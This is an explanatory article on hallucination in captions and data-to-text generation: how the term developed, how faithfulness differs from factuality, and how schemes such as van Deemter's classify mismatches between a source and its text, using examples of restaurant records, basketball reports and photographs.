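# Hallucination in Text Generated from Images and Data: Output the Source Does Not Support

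## Generating text from a source, and the errors called hallucination

In research on text generation, hallucination is content in a model's output that the source does not support. The source is the input that the text should express, such as a photograph or a database record. A caption contains a hallucination if it mentions a bench that does not appear in the photograph, and so does a restaurant description if it mentions a vegetarian menu that is not in the restaurant's record. Under this definition, even a true statement is a hallucination if the source does not support it, although many people now use the word for any false statement by a language model.

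These errors are serious because readers often cannot see the source, or rely on the generated text to avoid reading it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary of a patient's information form, where an invented detail could put the patient at risk. Automatic captions serve people with impaired vision, who may be unable to compare the caption with the picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which these users disagreed about whether a caption should cover more of the scene or contain fewer errors.

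### How a model writes from a source

Conditional text generation is the production of a text from a given input. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, set it out as a problem in probability. Let x be the source and y the text, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns each possible text a probability given the source, and this probability is a product with one factor for each token:

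P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the source and all the tokens before it. The model generates text in the same order, one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection procedure picks one to add to the text. This repeats until the text ends.

In principle the best output is the text with the highest total probability, but there are far too many possible texts to compare. Many systems therefore use beam search, which keeps only a handful of the most probable partial texts at each step. Other systems draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Li and colleagues point out that some random draws will land on improbable tokens, because a vocabulary of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens contains a great many of them.

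The model learns its probabilities from a dataset that pairs each source with a reference text, usually written by a person. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, trained models to write basketball reports from game statistics. One component of their basic model turned each record (a player, a type of statistic and a value) into a list of numbers. Another produced the report word by word, weighting some records more heavily than others at each step. Training adjusted the whole model to raise the probability of the words in the human report. Captioning models of the same period worked in much the same way, but used features from an image-recognition network instead of records.

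This training objective rewards matching the words of the reference text but does not measure whether the source supports them. A word can have a high probability because of something in the source or because it often follows the words already written, and the objective does not separate these two causes.

Older systems avoided much of the difficulty by filling slots in sentences that people had written in advance. Their output was stiff but usually reliable, and van Deemter (2024) observes in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* that evaluators of rule-based systems sometimes took accuracy for granted. Templates can still produce unsupported content. The template system that Wiseman and colleagues built for comparison ended its reports with a stock sentence about the teams' next games, in which the opponents were always the Dallas Mavericks and the Bulls, although the statistics of the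 game being reported contain nothing about either fixture.

### A restaurant record and a photograph

Data-to-text generation produces text from structured data such as tables, database records or knowledge graphs. Van Deemter gives the example of a record with three fields: type (restaurant), food (Italian) and price (low). The sentence "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" expresses the whole record and adds nothing. If a system writes "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", the word "veggie" is a hallucination, because no field supports it. The sentence "x is an Italian restaurant" contains no hallucination but leaves out the price, which is an omission.

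Rohrbach and colleagues open their paper with an example from image captioning, a photograph of a woman on a phone. Neural Baby Talk, a captioning model that builds its sentences around the output of an object detector, produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. A competing model called TopDown produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which the picture fully supports. Rohrbach and colleagues named the error in the longer caption object hallucination.

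Both tasks are what Li and colleagues call non-open-ended, meaning that the input holds all the information the output needs, and often more. Writing a story from an opening line, by contrast, requires invention. The two tasks differ in how much of the source the text should cover. A system that verbalizes a three-field record can reasonably mention all three fields, but a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list every object in view. Van Deemter concludes that it still makes sense to require a caption to follow from the source, but that the requirement to express all of the source needs modification.

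Checking support is also much easier for the restaurant sentence than for a description of a photograph. A judge can compare the restaurant sentence with three fields, and the main difficulty is wording, such as whether "affordable" is a fair rendering of a low price. A photograph has no fields, so the judge must look at it and decide what it shows, or rely on someone else's list of objects, which will be incomplete.

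### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, and factual if every claim in it is true in the world. An output with one property usually has the other, but the restaurant record shows how it can have only one.

Suppose the restaurant serves only vegetarian food, but the record has no field for this. A sentence that calls the restaurant "veggie" is factual, because it is true, but unfaithful, because the record does not support it. Now suppose the restaurant has doubled its prices since someone last updated the record. A sentence that calls it "affordable" is faithful to the record but no longer factual. The remedy is to correct the database, since a better text generator would repeat the mistake.

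True but unsupported content is common in at least one related task, text summarization. Li and colleagues cite a finding that more than half of the hallucinated entities (names of people, places and the like) in that task were factual. The proportion may be quite different for captions or match reports. Ji and colleagues accept that such additions can give readers useful background, but note that most researchers still treat them with caution because they can't be verified from the source. That caution seems right for anyone who has to judge these texts, because a reader can't tell from the text whether the model retained a true detail from its training data or produced it by chance.

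Researchers use different terms for this distinction. Ji and colleagues reserve "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge, but they note that other researchers treat the source as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. Li and colleagues use "factual consistency" for agreement with the input and "factual correctness" for agreement with the world. Readers therefore need to know what the evaluators compared the text with to interpret a "factuality" score. Researchers also disagree on the formal definitions, which depend on first deciding what counts as the source.

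### The datasets

Much of the evidence on these errors comes from five datasets.

- MSCOCO is a collection of photographs with captions by human writers and with labels that mark where objects from 80 categories appear in each picture.
- RotoWire contains about 4,900 professionally written reports on basketball games, on average 337 words long, each with the statistics of its game in 628 records.
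- WikiBio pairs the fact tables of Wikipedia biographies with single sentences about their subjects, and has about 728,000 examples.
- ToTTo, which Parikh and colleagues released in 2020, pairs Wikipedia tables in which certain cells carry a highlight with one-sentence descriptions of those cells.
- E2E pairs short restaurant records with descriptions of a sentence or a few sentences.

The E2E records are fuller versions of van Deemter's example. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) reproduces one for The Mill, a family-friendly restaurant by the river near Café Rouge, with English food, a moderate price range and a customer rating of 3 out of 5. The figures for RotoWire and WikiBio come from Wiseman and colleagues, who created RotoWire because the existing datasets had short texts and simple records.

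### How the word changed its meaning

Computer scientists used the word "hallucination" long before current language models. Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, traces it to a 1982 report by John Tait on an early text-analysis program called FRUMP. Tait described a "hallucination of matches", in which the program found what it was built to expect in an incoming text, whatever the text actually said. He thought the program should probably have produced no analysis and indicated that it could not process the text. Researchers working on images used the word more favourably, for something their systems were designed to do. Eric Mjolsness used it in 1985 for generating clean fingerprint patterns from random input, and Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it around 2000 for the extra pixels that their method added to sharpen low-resolution faces.

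In data-to-text generation, the use of "hallucinate" for unsupported additions dates from July 2017 or earlier. Wiseman and colleagues printed a report that one of their models had written about a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets. The report opened with a Jazz win in Salt Lake City, then described the Rockets securing the victory "in front of their home crowd". Wiseman and colleagues distinguished this phrase from the report's other errors, such as team records that the model had copied to the wrong team. They wrote that the model "hallucinates factual statements" and that the phrase, though presumably likely according to the language model, was incorrect and unsupported by the game's statistics. Later usage would distinguish between false statements and unsupported ones.

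In machine translation, "hallucination" first referred to a more extreme failure. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, kept this usage and placed hallucinations, including what they called detached outputs, at the extreme end of translation errors. A single invented phrase in an otherwise sound translation would hardly qualify, whereas Rohrbach and colleagues, who adopted the word for captioning in 2018, applied it to captions that mentioned even one absent object. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, credit the translation researchers with the original notion, but the basketball example is earlier.

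By 2022, hallucination was commonly defined as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which Ji and colleagues called the most inclusive and standard meaning. The usage then changed as people began asking language models questions without supplying a document. Van Deemter explains that the older definition does not fit these cases because, when a model answers an unrestricted question or writes an essay, it is difficult to say what input the text expresses, so a judge can only assess whether the text is true.

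Recent definitions show this drift. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the broad meaning as "plausible yet nonfactual content", with no mention of a source. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), a thesis, distinguishes content that conflicts with world knowledge from content that conflicts with a source, and uses "hallucination" only for the first. The definition can determine whether an answer counts as a hallucination. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open question answering might not, because it is true.

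The newer sense also has its own statistics. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a November post by a firm that tests language models, gives "hallucination rates" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their maximum effort settings. The figures come from a test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original version: 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer with no documents and no tools, under an instruction to answer only when confident. The rate is

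incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate differs from the share of all answers that are false. GPT-5, for example, answered 39% of the questions correctly in the 2025 test and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions (81% of the remaining 61%). The 2026 figure for Astra means that it gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not get right, and gave a partial answer or declined on the rest. The lowest rate on the firm's page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

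This measure does not involve a source in the sense that applies to captions and match reports. Jackson and colleagues contrast their test with those that look for contradictions of the input. The 59% and 4% figures do not estimate how often a model would describe a bench that is not in a photograph or a home crowd that is not in a table of statistics. The same firm still uses the older meaning of hallucination in its version of a benchmark for legal work, which checks each document a model produces against the source files for its task. A document that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

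## Deciding what the source is and what it supports

Before judging a caption or a match report, an evaluator must decide what counts as its source and how much support each claim needs. Evaluators have made these decisions in different ways. Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues found substantial variation in definitions and terminology across 64 studies with human evaluations of hallucination in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*.

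### A framework for stating the choices

Liu and colleagues, who devised the Sherlock Holmes example, argue that every evaluation makes four choices, usually without stating them.

- The reference world is the set of facts and rules against which the judge checks the output. It can be a document, a database, a simulator or some combination of these.
- The view function selects the part of the reference world that the model can see.
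- The conflict policy determines which source prevails when two of them disagree.
- The truth function gives each claim in the output one of three values: true, false or unknown.

Let x be the input, y the output and C(y) the set of claims that y makes. The output contains a hallucination if and only if

T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y),

where T is the truth function for the chosen reference world and conflict policy.

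Suppose van Deemter's three-field restaurant record (Italian food, low price) is the whole reference world, the model sees all of it, and nothing else may override it. The sentence "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" then makes four claims. The claims that x is a restaurant and is Italian are true. The claim that it is affordable is true if the judge accepts "affordable" as a description of a low price. Whether x is veggie is unknown.

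If the system writes "Norwegian" instead of "Italian", a judge can call the claim false only by assuming that a restaurant has just one cuisine. The three fields do not contain this rule. Without it, the restaurant might serve both Italian and Norwegian food, and the truth of the claim would be unknown.

The view function matters when the model receives less information than the judge. Suppose the database has a fourth field marking the restaurant as vegetarian, but the developers did not pass it to the model. "Veggie" is then true according to the full database but still unknown from the three fields the model received, so the model could only have guessed it. The ToTTo dataset has the same problem when a sentence uses a cell that isn't highlighted, because the table supports the sentence but the highlighted cells it was supposed to describe do not.

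An input with several parts needs a policy for resolving conflicts between them. If the model also receives a customer review that calls the restaurant expensive, someone has to decide whether the review or the price field prevails. Liu and colleagues accept that such policies may be subjective, and that how to split a text into claims is also the evaluator's choice. They defend the framework by arguing that evaluators already make these choices, and that readers need to know them to interpret and compare the results.

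### Content that the record neither confirms nor rules out

Under this definition, "veggie" is not a hallucination, since no claim in the sentence is false. Researchers who study faithfulness would disagree. Ji and colleagues treat a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. In their example, the document reports the approval of an Ebola vaccine, and the summary states that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. They call this statement an extrinsic hallucination, meaning content that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

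Liu and colleagues present their definition as including the earlier ones, but taken literally it leaves out extrinsic hallucination, as one of their own examples shows. A model receives a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country with no real capital, and answers that the capital is Freedstadt and the population two million. The capital makes the answer a hallucination, but the population, which the model also invented, only gets the value "unknown".

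An evaluator can restore the older verdict by changing the truth function. The closed-world assumption in logic treats any statement that is not in a knowledge base as false, whereas an open-world reading treats it as unknown. (The paper *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) uses "open world" in another sense, for conditions in which new inputs need not resemble the training data.) Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, turn the two readings into rules for checking a claim against evidence:

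- Closed-world rule: accept the claim if the evidence supports every part of it, and otherwise reject it.
- Open-world rule: reject the claim if the evidence contradicts it, and otherwise accept it.

The closed-world rule rejects "veggie" because no field supports it, and the open-world rule accepts it because no field contradicts it.

Neither rule considers whether the restaurant really is vegetarian. The factual-correctness criterion in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) does. It counts an answer as hallucinated if the reference contradicts at least one of its claims, or if at least one specific, checkable claim is untrue. The paper also defines a faithfulness criterion, which matches the closed-world rule and counts an answer as hallucinated if the reference doesn't give sufficient evidence for every claim.

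| Word in the output | Open-world rule | Closed-world rule | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Norwegian", if a restaurant can have only one cuisine | reject | reject | reject |
| "veggie", and the restaurant is vegetarian | accept | reject | accept |
| "veggie", and the restaurant is not vegetarian | accept | reject | reject |

The choice of criterion can greatly change how many hallucinations are found. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small language models to 300 general questions, and a human annotator labelled each answer for factual correctness. They had seven language models judge the same answers under differently worded instructions. The annotator found hallucinations in 134 of the 300 answers written by Llama-3-8B. GPT-5.4 found them in 243 when its instructions described faithfulness to the reference, and in 141 when they described factual correctness.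 For Claude Opus 4.7 the counts were 145 and 133, so the two judges apparently interpreted the faithfulness instructions very differently.

The references in this experiment were short answers, which support almost no elaboration. A full table or a photograph supports much more, so the gap may well be smaller for reports and captions. Valjakka and colleagues also limit their criticism to tests meant to measure factual correctness. They accept that faithfulness is often the right target when a task supplies its own evidence.

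Instructions can also shift a judge towards the open-world or closed-world rule. Liu, Rao and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Flash check scientific claims with instructions based on each rule. It accepted more claims under the open-world instructions than under the closed-world ones, and its behaviour without either fell in between. An evaluator who only asks a model whether a text is "supported" therefore can't assume that it will apply the closed-world rule.

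### Choosing between the two readings

The closed-world reading suits sources that are complete by design. If a basketball box score lists every player who took part, a player missing from it did not score, and a report that credits him with ten points is wrong. The restaurant record, by contrast, has no field for vegetarian food, so the lack of any mention is not evidence about the menu. Such gaps are the main argument for an open-world reading.

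Taken strictly, the closed-world assumption can also make unsupported negative statements seem supported. If everything absent from the record is false, a system could write "x has no vegetarian dishes" about a restaurant whose record doesn't mention vegetarian food. Under the rule from *When Verification Fails*, both "veggie" and "not veggie" are rejected, because the record supports neither. Rejecting a claim in this sense means only that the source gives no basis for it, which is enough for judging faithfulness.

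Some evidence supports distrusting claims that a judge cannot check. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, studied basketball reports by people and by neural systems. Their annotation scheme has a category for statements that are impossible or too slow to check, such as claims about a player's ambitions. They note that such statements could be true but were almost always false in the neural systems' reports, probably because the systems had no data to base them on. Models with more background knowledge may guess better, so this evidence may be weaker for current systems.

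The framework's companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), is also stricter than the formal definition. *HalluWorld* tested models with 529 questions about the recorded output of computer sessions. Of these, 107 tested for "uncertainty overclaim", in which a model gives a definite answer although the evidence is insufficient. This fits the definition if a definite answer also implies that the evidence settles the matter. Similarly, a sentence offered as a description of the restaurant record implies that its content comes from the record. For "veggie", that implied claim is false, so the sentence contains a hallucination even under the formal definition, which counts only false claims.

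The sensible default for most captions and data-based reports is to count unsupported claims as hallucinations but record them separately from contradictions. Van Deemter's logical categories, for example, distinguish the two. Someone who later decides that harmless additions are acceptable can then recalculate the results without judging every text again.

### Additions that happen to be true

Some true statements contradict the source. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is factually correct, but it misreports the passage, and *FaithBench* counts it as a hallucination. This verdict is easier to defend than one against a true "veggie", because the summary would mislead readers about what the passage says.

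*Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) uses "factual hallucination" for names and other entities that are correct in the world but do not follow from the source document. How common factual hallucinations are depends on the model and on what the researchers count. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), people checked 1,869 summaries that annotators had already marked as containing hallucinations. The system with the most unfaithful but factual summaries, which used a pretrained language model, produced them in 7.8% of cases. Li and colleagues cite the finding that more than half of hallucinated entities were factual, but that finding comes from counting single entities rather than whole summaries. The two figures do not contradict each other, because one false detail makes a whole summary non-factual.

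Thomson and colleagues judged basketball reports by whether their statements were true in the real world. They argue that this standard suits complex reports better and is easier to define and easier for annotators to apply. An annotator can look up where a game took place without working out whether the location follows from a large set of statistics. However, this kind of evaluation does not measure faithfulness. A system gets full credit for a correct guess and can be penalized for an error that was already in its data.

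### Inferences from data

Even under a strict standard, a report can contain statements that match no single field in the data. Thomson and colleagues reproduce a sportswriter's account of a November 2014 game in which the Orlando Magic beat the Detroit Pistons 107–93. A margin of 14 points follows by subtraction. The sportswriter wrote that all five Orlando starters scored in double digits, which a judge can confirm from their totals of 25, 24, 14, 12 and 11. The sportswriter also credited Nikola Vučević, who had 25 points and 14 rebounds, with a "double-double", which means ten or more in exactly two of points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks. Checking that statement takes the definition as well as arithmetic. All these statements are faithful if the task allows the writer to use the sport's usual vocabulary.

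The same account includes two statements that nobody could derive from the statistics of this one game: that Orlando had won three of its last four games, and that it would play the Los Angeles Clippers next. The source would support both if it included the season's results and fixtures, so the judge has to know exactly what the system received.

Derived claims are also easy to misjudge. Liu, Rao and colleagues wrote false claims in which the most prominent part was correct and the error appeared only when a reader combined several pieces of the evidence, such as two columns of a table. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 89% of ordinary false claims about scientific tables but only 74% of the claims written this way. For charts, its rejection rate fell from 87.3% to 60.6%. A human or automatic judge that checks only the most prominent part of a claim will miss such errors.

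Other inferences are probable but not certain. In an example from Thomson and colleagues, the data lists the Memphis Grizzlies as the home team but does not give the location. A system could learn from its training texts that Grizzlies home games take place in Memphis, and it would nearly always be right, with exceptions such as games the league stages abroad. A judge of faithfulness has to mark an error in any report that places the game in Memphis, whereas a judge of real-world accuracy marks one only if the game was played elsewhere.

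Van Deemter met the same problem in a pilot study of commercial advertisements, where some generated texts included information that readers could infer from the input with high probability. He asks whether these are hallucinations but does not settle the question. An evaluator could add a background rule to the source, for instance that home games take place in the team's own city. This makes the inference legitimate, but the evaluator would then miss errors about home games played elsewhere, when a reader most needs the correct location. A better solution is to mark probable inferences separately, or to require wording that shows the writer is inferring.

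Vague words are also difficult to check, because reasonable judges will disagree about when they apply. Van Deemter asks whether "it's a warm day" follows from data that gives a temperature above 22 degrees Celsius, and the answer depends on the place and the season. Judges can reduce the disagreement by agreeing on thresholds beforehand, but some uses of vague words are wrong on any reasonable threshold. In the study by Thomson and colleagues, one generated report described the Grizzlies' "strong" first half, though they trailed 46–52 at halftime, and the annotation marks "strong" as an error.

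Some of the advertisements in van Deemter's pilot study contained vague praise, such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", that no field in the data supports. He encouraged the annotators to overlook these phrases because a customer would find it hard to prove them false in court. He recognizes that annotators are then judging whether the output is likely to be true rather than whether it follows from the input. This may be reasonable in advertising, where readers expect such praise and discount it. In a guide presented as a summary of customer reviews, the same phrase would be a factual claim about those reviews and would need support.

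A judge also has to consider what a sentence conveys beyond its literal meaning. Van Deemter would accept a forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" for a sunny day, although the phrase is not literally true. A literally true sentence can also mislead. Thomson and colleagues describe a generated report in which a sentence on a Grizzlies player's score is followed by "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the opposing team, and the word "added" leads the reader to think he played for the Grizzlies. They count this as an error, and a judge of faithfulness should do the same, since the data contradicts what the reader will understand.

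### Inferences from a photograph

People infer more from photographs than from tables, and those who write reference captions often do so. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, examined a collection of more than 30,000 photographs with five descriptions each. Researchers had assumed that such descriptions contain only information available from the image alone. One photograph shows a young woman and a bald man with crossed arms, standing indoors and looking at each other. Only one of its five descriptions keeps to what is visible. In the others, the man is her boss or manager, or the two are employees talking about work, and one has him scolding her "in a stern lecture".

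Van Miltenburg calls these additions unwarranted inferences, meaning statements that go beyond the visual data. After inspecting part of the collection, he sorted them into six categories: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation, and status or occupation. He showed that reference captions contain such inferences but did not estimate how often they occur.

Many of his examples concern occupation and relationships. Describers labeled a man in a workshop as a graphics designer, college-aged people as students, older people with children as parents, and a man and a woman as lovers. A judge can test such a claim by asking whether the photograph could look the same if the claim were false. A woman holding an infant looks the same whether she is the child's mother, aunt or nanny, so the photograph supports "a woman holding a baby" but not "mother". A judge should not apply the test too strictly.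 The phone in a woman's hand could be a toy, and a judge who insisted on certainty about every such detail would have to reject almost every caption. The standard has to be what a careful observer would accept without relying on stereotypes about the people shown.

A claim can fail this standard even when observers agree on it. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports the same kinds of speculation among Dutch and German describers. For one photograph, people writing in Dutch, English and German all suggested that a woman was the grandmother. They may well have been right, but their agreement could equally reflect shared expectations about older women with children. A judge who accepts a claim because several reference captions contain it may only be confirming a common assumption.

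Mood is closer to the visible evidence. A caption that says "happy" instead of "smiling" interprets the face rather than just describing it. Stating someone's motives goes further, as when a Flickr30K annotator wrote that a man was fastening his climbing harness "in order to have some fun". Many evaluators would reasonably accept "happy" for a broad smile, but the man could just as easily be climbing for work or training.

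Similarly, a legible street sign can support naming the city in a photograph, but the appearance of the people in it cannot. Van Miltenburg found descriptions that called dark-skinned people African-American whether or not the photograph came from the United States. Such descriptions guess at both the people's nationality and the location.

The choice between open-world and closed-world readings matters again for things outside the frame. Another photograph shows people sitting in a gym, and describers wrote that they were watching a game, although any game is out of view. The open-world rule would accept this description because nothing in the picture excludes a game, but it would accept countless other unseen events for the same reason. If a caption is supposed to describe the picture, it is better to require that the picture support it.

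A photograph is closer to a complete record of what is inside its frame. If a clear picture shows the whole area around a standing woman and there is no bench, the picture contradicts "sitting on a bench" and doesn't just leave it unverified. This holds only for things that would be visible if they were there, so whether she has a small object in her bag remains unknown. It also doesn't hold for a list of labelled objects, because the list may leave out things that are in the photograph.

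These verdicts assume the photograph is the only source. A family album might come with names and relationships, and a news photograph usually comes with a location and a date. If the captioning system receives these details, "grandmother" may be fully supported. If only the judge has them, the word is true but the system's input does not support it, as with "veggie" when the developers withheld the vegetarian field.

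### Confident errors and alternative names

Some researchers want to define hallucination by how a model presents an error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for confident errors, meaning errors in responses that do not explicitly express uncertainty. They argue that these errors are more dangerous because readers get no cue to check them. They surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination. Of these, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four reported making that distinction in their own work.

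Kim and colleagues then classify hallucinations by asking the model the same question in different words and under different settings. If the model answers any variant correctly, the error is a "semantic illusion", and the model apparently had access to the knowledge. If every variant produces a confident error, it is a "confabulation". If no answer is correct but at least one expresses uncertainty, the case counts as uncertainty, not hallucination.

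Attention to expressed uncertainty is also useful for captions and reports. "The record does not indicate whether the restaurant is vegetarian" is faithful because anyone can check it against the record. Liu and colleagues also insist that "X is likely true" and "X is true" are different claims. But hedging a claim does not make the source support it. "She may be sitting on a bench" is still a bad caption for a photograph that clearly shows her standing.

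The requirement of incorrectness carries over less well, because unsupported additions that happen to be true would not count as hallucinations. The test with reworded questions is useful for finding causes. If a model leaves out the bench when it receives a slightly different instruction, it can probably read the picture correctly, and better instructions may be enough to fix the error. But the test classifies the model's behaviour on a question, while a judge usually has to assess a single text. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, which used factual questions without source documents, confabulations made up 36% of the labelled errors when all the instructions only asked for an answer. When they added an instruction that invited the model to admit uncertainty, that share fell to 4%, and the share labelled as uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Under their rules, a confident false answer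 can move out of the hallucination category because the model admitted uncertainty when asked in another way, even though the reader who received the confident answer is no better off.

Some researchers also object to the word "hallucination". Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication", and note that others favour "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. "Fabrication" fits an invented bench, but it poorly describes a basketball report that attaches a real statistic to the wrong team. "Confabulation" fits a report that ends with an invented next fixture because such reports usually end with one. It fits a misread table less well, since the model had the correct information and there was no gap to fill. "Hallucination" is practical because it is already established for all of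 these errors, as long as the evaluator states what the source was and whether unsupported claims count.

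## Classifying mismatches between source and output

After deciding what the source is and what it supports, a judge describes how the text departs from it. An invented vegetarian menu and a missing price are both mismatches, but they affect readers differently and need different corrections. Researchers have proposed many ways to classify these errors. Van Deemter compared three by applying each to the same four sentences about his restaurant record, which lists Italian food and a low price.

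### Three schemes and four sentences

Dušek and Kasner, in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, identify errors using entailment, the relation in which one statement must be true if another is. A correct text expresses all the facts in the input and nothing else. A text contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if some fact in the input does not follow from the text. Their example is a record that lists Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area. The sentence "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area" has both errors, because it adds a claim about children that is not in the record and omits the fact that Blue Spice is a pub.

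Ji and colleagues classify only the unsupported content. They call it intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In their basketball example, the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses. Writing "(18-4)" in the report is an intrinsic hallucination. The statement that Houston has won two straight games is extrinsic, because the table has no results from earlier games. Their chapter on data-to-text generation also describes extrinsic content as "irrelevant to the input". A team's recent form is clearly relevant to a match report, so that description fits this example poorly and the general definition is safer.

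Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, sort errors mainly by the kind of expression that is wrong. They chose categories that annotators without linguistic training could understand:

- Incorrect number, whether in digits or spelled out.
- Incorrect named entity, meaning a person, place, organisation or day of the week.
- Incorrect word, such as "on the road" for a game that the team will play at home.
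- Context error, a phrase that leads the reader to a false inference because of the text around it.
- Not checkable, for statements that an annotator cannot check or could check only with too much work.
- Other.

As in the later basketball study by Thomson and colleagues, annotators compare the text with the real world, not with the input data. Van Deemter gives these verdicts on the four sentences:

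| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | omission | no category | no category |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | hallucination | extrinsic | incorrect word |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | hallucination and omission | extrinsic | incorrect word |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | hallucination and omission | intrinsic | no category |

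The last column is debatable. If the restaurant is not Norwegian, "Norwegian" is surely an incorrect word, and van Deemter himself notes that an annotator might call it an incorrect named entity and "veggie" not checkable. Under this scheme, "veggie" is an error only if the restaurant does not serve vegetarian food.

Each scheme groups together sentences that differ in important ways. Two entailment checks alone cannot distinguish "a veggie restaurant" from "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", although the record leaves open whether the restaurant is vegetarian and, on van Deemter's reading, rules out that it is Norwegian. The intrinsic and extrinsic categories separate these two, but they do not distinguish "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", which expresses the whole record, from "a veggie restaurant", which omits the cuisine and the price. Thomson and Reiter's categories do not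 distinguish them either. Neither of these two schemes has a category for the missing price in "an Italian restaurant".

### Van Deemter's synthesis

Van Deemter combines the two entailment checks with a check for whether the source contradicts the output. In his notation, "input ⊨ output" means the output follows from the input, and "input ⊨ ¬output" means the input implies the output is false. The table shows the resulting categories for the restaurant and for a weather record that gives a temperature above 22 degrees Celsius.

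| Category | Input ⊨ output | Output ⊨ input | Restaurant | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | yes | yes | "an affordable Italian restaurant" | "above 22" |
| Too weak | yes | no | "an Italian restaurant" | "above 21" |
| Too strong | no | yes | "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | "above 23" |
| Logically independent | no | no, and input ⊭ ¬output | "a veggie restaurant" | "below 25" |
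| Contradictory | no | no, and input ⊨ ¬output | "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | "below 22" |

Each statement in the temperature example can be read as the range of temperatures it allows. An output follows from the record if its range contains the record's whole range. "Above 21" therefore follows from the record, "above 22", but is less informative. "Above 23" does not follow, because the true temperature could be 22.5, although the record would follow from the output. "Below 25" partly overlaps with the record: 24 degrees fits both, 30 fits only the record and 20 fits only the output. "Below 22" does not overlap with the record, so the two cannot both be true.

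Van Deemter assumes that Thomson and Reiter would mark all four inaccurate temperatures as incorrect numbers. But Thomson and Reiter ask annotators to mark only false statements, and "above 21" is true whenever the record is true, so marking it as incorrect seems too strict.

Tautologies and self-contradictions are the two remaining special cases. A tautology, such as "x is Italian or not", is true in every situation, so it follows from any record. It therefore belongs with the outputs that are too weak, although it conveys nothing. A self-contradictory output cannot be true in any situation. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including the record, so this output belongs with those that are too strong. Van Deemter gives each case its own subcategory. His example of a self-contradiction, "a veggie steak restaurant", depends on what "steak" means, because a restaurant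 could serve meatless steaks. A forecast of a temperature "above 25 and below 20" would be a clearer example.

### Limits of the logical categories

Without the rule that a restaurant has just one cuisine, the "Norwegian" sentence would be logically independent rather than contradictory. The design of the database also affects the classification. Van Deemter treats vegetarian as a value of a separate style field, so it is compatible with Italian food. If "vegetarian" were instead a value of a food field that allowed only one value per restaurant, "veggie" would contradict "Italian". An evaluator who wants to count contradictions must therefore first decide which values exclude each other.

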